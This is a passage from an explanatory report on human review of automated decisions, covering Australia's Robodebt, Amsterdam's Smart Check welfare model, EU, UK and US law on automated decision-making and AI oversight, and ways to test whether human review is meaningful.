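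Elish does not claim that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, for example, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave six patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way of knowing it had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer after months of inquiries. People are more likely to blame an operator when they look for an explanation soon after a highly publicised accident.

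The concept suggests that anyone deploying an agent can test a proposed review step by asking whether reviewers could prevent the mistakes they would be accountable for. A caseworker who has to approve 400 decisions a day without access to the claimants' records would be accountable for the agent's mistakes but unable to prevent most of them.

### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to 2010–11. It began with pilots in 2015 and drew heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but continued until November 2019, when the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income. This chronology comes from APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a government agency's overview of the public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes.

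The Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients had to report every fortnight with the tax office's annual figure. It divided the annual figure by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result did not match what the person had reported, according to Information Age.

In a hypothetical case, a woman is out of work for the first half of the tax year and truthfully reports no income. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. In this simplified example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

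| Each fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $0 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $50 | No claim |
| Apparent overpayment | $450 | $0 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to $5,850. She owes nothing, and both of the records that the department compared are accurate.

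Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. The inquiry's expert on the method wrote in Austaxpolicy that such steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and particularly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. The errors also tend to disadvantage recipients. People usually claim benefits when they are earning least, so their average for the year overstates their income in the fortnights they claim for.

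Ignoring small mismatches would not have fixed this problem. The woman in the example has a mismatch of $1,000 a fortnight, larger than many genuine overpayments would produce. Only a record of when she earned the money, such as her payslips, could show that she owed nothing.

The department had previously used tax data more safely. Staff manually reviewed mismatches, examining about 20,000 files a year where an overpayment seemed most likely. Under Robodebt, a mismatch became the basis for a debt, and recipients had to find evidence to disprove it, sometimes from years earlier. Those who did not respond could face debt collectors and lose their tax refunds. Removing the staff reviews also removed the limit on how many wrong debts the method could produce. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, and The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered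 more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

The Robodebt inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

Recipients could appeal, and tribunals repeatedly rejected the use of averaging, but the scheme continued. Appeals could correct individual decisions but could not change the rule behind them unless the department acted on the results. In 2020, the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement with the scheme's victims.

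Adding a human reviewer would not have been enough, because a caseworker who saw only the averaged figure would have calculated the same $5,850. The old reviews were valuable because staff could consult other information before deciding. A lawyer quoted by IDM sums up the inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", but the inquiry's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), is more precise when it calls income averaging "patently unreliable" if there is no other evidence.

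### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to avoid failures of this kind. Its Smart Check model scored welfare applications to select which ones to investigate further. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a higher share of their applications, and treat groups fairly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is based on the city's documents and code, and on statistical results the city produced for the journalists.

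The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant. Gender and ethnic background were not among them, though the designers knew that other information could act as a substitute for these. A score above 0.56 sent the application to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The model could not reject an application, but an investigation could be distressing in itself.

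The original model produced these results:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Among applicants who did not need investigating, non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be flagged, but flagged Dutch applicants were more likely to have been flagged wrongly. Chouldechova's identity predicts this conflict when base rates differ. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants needed investigating.

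The city decided to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged (the second row), so that the burden of unnecessary investigations would fall evenly. But if that share were 14% in both groups, non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating would still be more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones (about 35% compared with 26%).

To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. For example, the data might contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled as needing investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with that label. Reweighting would count each labelled Western applicant as 1.25 people and each unlabelled one as 0.83, and do the reverse for non-Western applicants. Half of each group would then have the label, so the model would be less likely to treat information associated with nationality as a sign of risk.

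The city tested the model before and after reweighting on past applications, and investigators checked the results without any consequences for the applicants. The original model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. After reweighting, the two rates were almost the same. But the reweighted model had a larger gap in how reliable its flags were, and a larger gap in wrong flags between full-time parents, whom the original model already wrongly flagged more often, and other applicants.

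Amsterdam also compared the model with its caseworkers and found that they were biased too. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and seemed less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. The reweighted model looked substantially fairer than the caseworkers in this test. During the pilot, the city said in its public algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and could select applications for investigation better than staff could.

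The live pilot, from June to August 2023, did not confirm this. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It mostly led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the chance that an investigation was warranted barely changed. The city announced in November 2023 that it was shelving the model.

The extra investigations probably happened because the label was more common in the training data than in service, which made the scores too high. More than half of the applications in the training data had the label, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. If the true rates were 50% in training and 7% in service, the base-rate correction described earlier would turn a score of 0.56 into a probability of about 9%. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93 to flag only people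 who more probably than not needed investigating. These figures are rough because the training data came from people whom staff had already chosen to investigate, who may have differed from ordinary applicants in other ways. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. Like the caseworkers' earlier bias, it was against women and Dutch applicants. This might mean that the investigators' judgements affected the results, since they decided which flags were wrong. The mix of applicants may also have changed, or chance may have played a part, since the pilot lasted only three months. Having caseworkers screen a random half of the applications during the pilot would have helped to separate these explanations, but the city had completely replaced their screening with the model.

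### What the cases share and where they differ

Boeing, Uber and the Australian government each had a better check available than the one they used. The 737 MAX had a second sensor, Uber's car had Volvo's braking system, and the welfare department had staff who knew how to review a mismatch. Using these checks would have required Boeing to solve a technical problem, Uber to run fewer test cars and the department to pursue fewer debts. Instead, they relied on people to do more than they reliably could. Pilots had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault in seconds, test drivers had to watch an almost faultless system for hours, and welfare recipients had to produce old payslips.

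The need for speed could justify acting without human review in some of these systems but not others. No one can approve each movement of an aircraft's tail or each use of a car's brakes, so protection has to come from comparing sensors, limiting what the software can do and braking early. Robodebt pursued debts that were often years old, and waiting a few more weeks for a payslip would have done the government little harm. The main argument for acting automatically was that it saved on staff costs.

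Amsterdam handled the evidence differently from the other cases. It chose a fairness measure, tested the model where mistakes could not hurt anyone, ran a limited pilot and stopped when the results were poor. The pilot still put applicants through unnecessary investigations, but the harm lasted three months, whereas Robodebt continued for almost three years after it had attracted heavy criticism. Thresholds and training weights are easy to change, but Amsterdam's experience suggests that it is difficult to find out in time that they are wrong.

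### What investigations cannot show

Investigations start from failures, so they can't show how often systems fail, and many systems may have the same weakness without ever causing an accident serious enough to investigate. Hindsight also makes the need for a missing check look more obvious than it was, and claims that the check would have prevented the accident often rest on simulations, such as Volvo's.

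A single accident gives only a vague estimate of the accident rate, even when the uneventful trips are counted. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. One death in that distance is consistent with a true rate anywhere between one in 100,000 miles and one in 22 million. The estimate is also biased upwards because it uses the route where the crash happened and leaves out the miles Uber's cars drove elsewhere.

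Smart Check is a partial exception. Lighthouse Reports requested the city's records in January 2023, before the pilot, so the model's failure was not the reason for the investigation. Lighthouse also obtained error rates, which accident reports seldom contain. But those rates cover only one model in one city, and the journalists could not see individual cases. The city ran the analysis for them and could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

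Accident reports also contain little information about the occasions when human oversight worked. Uber's operators were supposed to press an icon marked "Critical" after taking over in a potentially hazardous situation. The number of presses per mile would give some idea of how often the system needed a human to take over. That figure would still be too low, because it would omit hazards that distracted operators did not notice.

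## Where the law requires human review

The Australian government dropped staff reviews from Robodebt mainly because of their cost. The law now limits the choice to remove human review from many consequential decisions. European rules can require a person to take part no matter how accurate the agent is, and they also set requirements for the agent's data and settings.

### When a score counts as the decision

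Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

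Article 22 has no exception for accurate systems. A welfare office whose agent holds payments by itself would probably need a law authorising this, even if the agent were right 99.9% of the time. The article also covers all automated processing of personal data, not only AI, so it would apply to simple arithmetic like Robodebt's income averaging.

The EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Case C‑634/21* (2023) largely prevents organisations from avoiding the rule by having one company calculate a score and another act on it. A German woman had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score but not how it had weighted her data, calling the weighting a trade secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

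The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also worried that applicants would be left without an explanation if only the bank's action counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

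As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, this conclusion depends on a factual finding about how lenders use the score. The ruling sets no agreement rate above which a person's involvement stops counting. In the claims example, the weak reviewers uphold 77% of the agent's flags and the good reviewers 40%. But if 98% of an agent's flags were correct, a perfect reviewer would uphold 98% of them. A high agreement rate is therefore a reason to examine a review more closely, but it does not prove that the review is a formality.

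The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, separately from its changes to the AI Act, so operators should check the wording in force.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many that affect access to jobs, education and essential services. Under the oversight rule, given in the European Commission's *Article 14* (version of 27 July 2026), overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely.

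Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not require a person to approve every decision. The power to interrupt may be enough for one agent, while another needs approval before each action. An operator in the EU also has to consider the GDPR, because a stop button may help to satisfy the AI Act but would not by itself involve a person in the individual decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR covers.

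The article names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Awareness may not be enough, because in a European Commission experiment a biased model shifted professionals' choices despite a warning.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as identifying people in camera images by their faces. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. One of them may be the person operating the system, according to Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, although these are among the uses where a false match can do the most harm.

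Two people who check a match separately may still make the same mistakes. In the face-matching experiment described earlier, untrained volunteers accepted 21% of the false matches at the strictest setting. Two such volunteers would both accept about 4% if their errors were independent, but about 13% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Requiring two confirmations also rejects more correct matches. The volunteers recognised 67% of the true pairs, so two of them with independent errors would both confirm only 45%. Trained staff looking at easier images should do better, but they would face the same trade-off.

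### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that delays to technical standards and guidance contributed to the decision to postpone them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amending act, on EUR-Lex, also sets out what happens to systems already in use:

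| High-risk system | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Used in a listed area, such as employment, education, policing or essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, or itself such a product | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date, intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Already in use before the relevant date, other operators | Only after a significant change to the design |

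The rule in the last row could discourage lenders from improving old credit-scoring models. If retraining a model counts as a significant change, a lender that retrains one to correct its errors has to meet the new rules, which it could avoid by leaving the errors in place. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies whether or not the lender retrains the model.

The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Operators previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff understood AI well enough. They now have to support staff in developing that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The separate requirement that competent, trained people check biometric matches remains.

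### Accuracy, data and redundancy

Even with human review, a provider must get the system's own settings right. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life, and its instructions must state that level and the metrics used to measure it.

How much a stated accuracy tells an operator depends on which measure the provider chooses. The agent in the claims example decides 9,490 of 10,000 claims correctly, so its provider could state an accuracy of 94.9%. Yet 73% of its flags are wrong, and a system that paid every claim would be 98% accurate. An operator should also ask for the two error rates, the base rate in the test and a measure of calibration.

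The European Commission's *Article 10* requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be sufficiently representative and to take account of the setting in which the system will operate. Providers must also look for and address biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. If a service has a fraud rate of 2%, using a pilot sample with 10% fraud without correcting for the difference would be hard to reconcile with these duties.

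To compare error rates between ethnic groups, an operator needs to know people's ethnicity, which is sensitive data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the amendments allow providers and deployers of all AI systems to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, this permission covered only high-risk systems. Article 10 requires operators to look for bias in high-risk systems, but the new provision doesn't require anyone to do so.

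The law has fewer requirements for cross-checks. Article 15 of the EU AI Act lists redundancy, such as backup systems, as one way to make a system robust, but it does not require a second source for each decision. The GDPR, however, requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An agency that relies on month-old earnings records may therefore need a cross-check to meet that duty, even if a caseworker makes the final decision.

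### The United Kingdom's new rules

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. Erskine-Fox describes the change in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive approach based on safeguards. The new rules apply to decisions made since 5 February 2026. People can still ask for human intervention and contest a significant automated decision, but in most cases the operator no longer needs one of the old exceptions. Stricter rules remain where sensitive data are involved, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026).

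Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling (automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour).

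The change makes it easier for a claims agent that uses only earnings and address records to hold payments automatically and offer human review afterwards. A claimant who can contest the hold only afterwards may be unable to pay that week's rent. An agent that decides disability claims would use health data and face the stricter rules.

The ICO began consulting on new guidance in March 2026. Until courts or regulators settle what "meaningful" human involvement requires, an operator that relies on a quick human sign-off risks a finding that its decisions were solely automated and that it owed people the safeguards for such decisions.

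### Federal and state rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22 for private companies. Government agencies, however, must respect the constitutional right to due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stops someone's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, as long as one was available later.

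Under *Mathews*, courts should weigh the importance of the person's interest, the risk of error and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. These factors resemble the quantities in the escalation rule, although judges weigh them without a formula. Under this test, a reviewer who seldom corrects errors would add little as a safeguard.

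In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them and provide human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also offer people timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies can waive these requirements in some circumstances, and a later administration can replace the memorandum without new legislation.

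Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as states building rules for their own agencies, with measures such as impact assessments and human review. California has adopted privacy regulations for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. These businesses must generally let people opt out, but in many cases they can instead offer an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. Businesses already using the technology have until January 2027 to comply.

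California defines human involvement in unusual detail. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A caseworker who sees only a score and an "approve" button would fail at least the second condition.

### Green's objection to oversight mandates

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some protected officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and some required human input to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them depend on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people do badly.

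He also argues that a mandate can make matters worse by legitimising a flawed system. An agency can answer critics of an inaccurate tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. That reassurance may get the tool adopted, and when an error gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. The Home Office gave this kind of answer when it defended the police face-search software by pointing to human checks that the laboratory had not tested.

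A human review can also meet a legal requirement and still do harm. In the claims example, the weak reviewers would satisfy a rule that only required a person to look at every flag, but using them was worse than having no review when missed frauds were very costly.

Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that their planned oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. A benefits agency might get suitable evidence by repeating the experiments' three-way comparison on its own settled claims. If caseworkers did not improve the agent's decisions, the agency could not cite their review as a reason to adopt the agent.

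Defenders of human review also argue that it provides accountability as well as accuracy, because a named official can give reasons, answer questions from a court and face discipline. This is a good argument for making someone responsible, but not necessarily the caseworker. The manager who chose the threshold and the caseload often had more control over the error, and blaming the caseworker creates the moral crumple zone described earlier.

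People may also have a right to be heard, whether or not a hearing makes decisions more accurate on average. Someone who loses their income can reasonably want to explain their circumstances to a person who can respond. Experiments that score only right and wrong answers do not measure the benefit of being heard, which depends on a reviewer who listens and is able and willing to change the decision.

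The reply with the most direct evidence is that human reviewers can handle cases that no score anticipates. A claimant may have missed a deadline because she was in hospital, and the agent may have no field for that, but a caseworker can ask her. The child-welfare screeners who followed wrong scores less often than right ones also had information from the caller. This argument is much weaker when reviewers have only the information the machine had, as when they compare two photographs of a face.

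Green's proposal could also hold algorithms to a higher standard than the staff they replace. Amsterdam's caseworkers were also biased, and the city discovered this only because it was testing a model. An agency that must prove that its AI agent works, but never has to examine its existing process, may keep the worse of the two. It would avoid this by testing both on the same cases.

### Evidence that a review is meaningful

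Evidence from before adoption that human oversight works can also go out of date. Spatola reports that in his own research, people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at detecting even obvious errors. He warns that oversight can become "procedural theater" and recommends testing whether staff still notice failures after repeated use.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes a range of evidence regulators could demand, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but not whether anyone would press the button in time.

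Records of the time spent on each case are easy to keep and can show that a workload is impossible. A caseworker who decides 400 cases in a 7.5-hour day has just over a minute for each. If reading a file takes five minutes, most of those reviews cannot be meaningful. Longer times don't prove that a review was meaningful, because a reviewer may leave a file open while doing something else or read it carefully and still defer to the agent.

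Reviewers have to be able to overturn a decision in practice as well as on paper. If agreeing takes one click but disagreeing requires a written report and a supervisor's approval, the procedure favours agreeing with the agent. An auditor can compare the work each takes, check whether reversals take effect, and ask what happened to staff who often disagreed. A target for overturning decisions would be a mistake, since reviewers could meet it by changing correct decisions.

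Planting errors tests reviewers' performance more directly. The operator attaches deliberately wrong machine decisions to settled cases, adds them to the normal queue, and counts how many the reviewers correct. It should also plant correct decisions, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned everything would get a perfect score. Using settled cases avoids delaying anyone's payment.

In the claims example, each of the 15 reviewers could receive one planted error and one planted right decision a day. At ten minutes each, these would add five hours a day to the team's 112. After ten working days, the team would have seen 150 planted errors. If it corrected 80% of them, the margin of error on that rate would be about six percentage points. Each reviewer would have seen only ten planted errors, too few to judge that person fairly.

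The test has to resemble ordinary work. If reviewers can recognise the planted cases, or the cases contain only obvious mistakes, the test will overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Operators can plant only the kinds of error they already know about. To find others, they need to investigate a random sample of reviewed decisions in full, using information that neither the agent nor the reviewer had.
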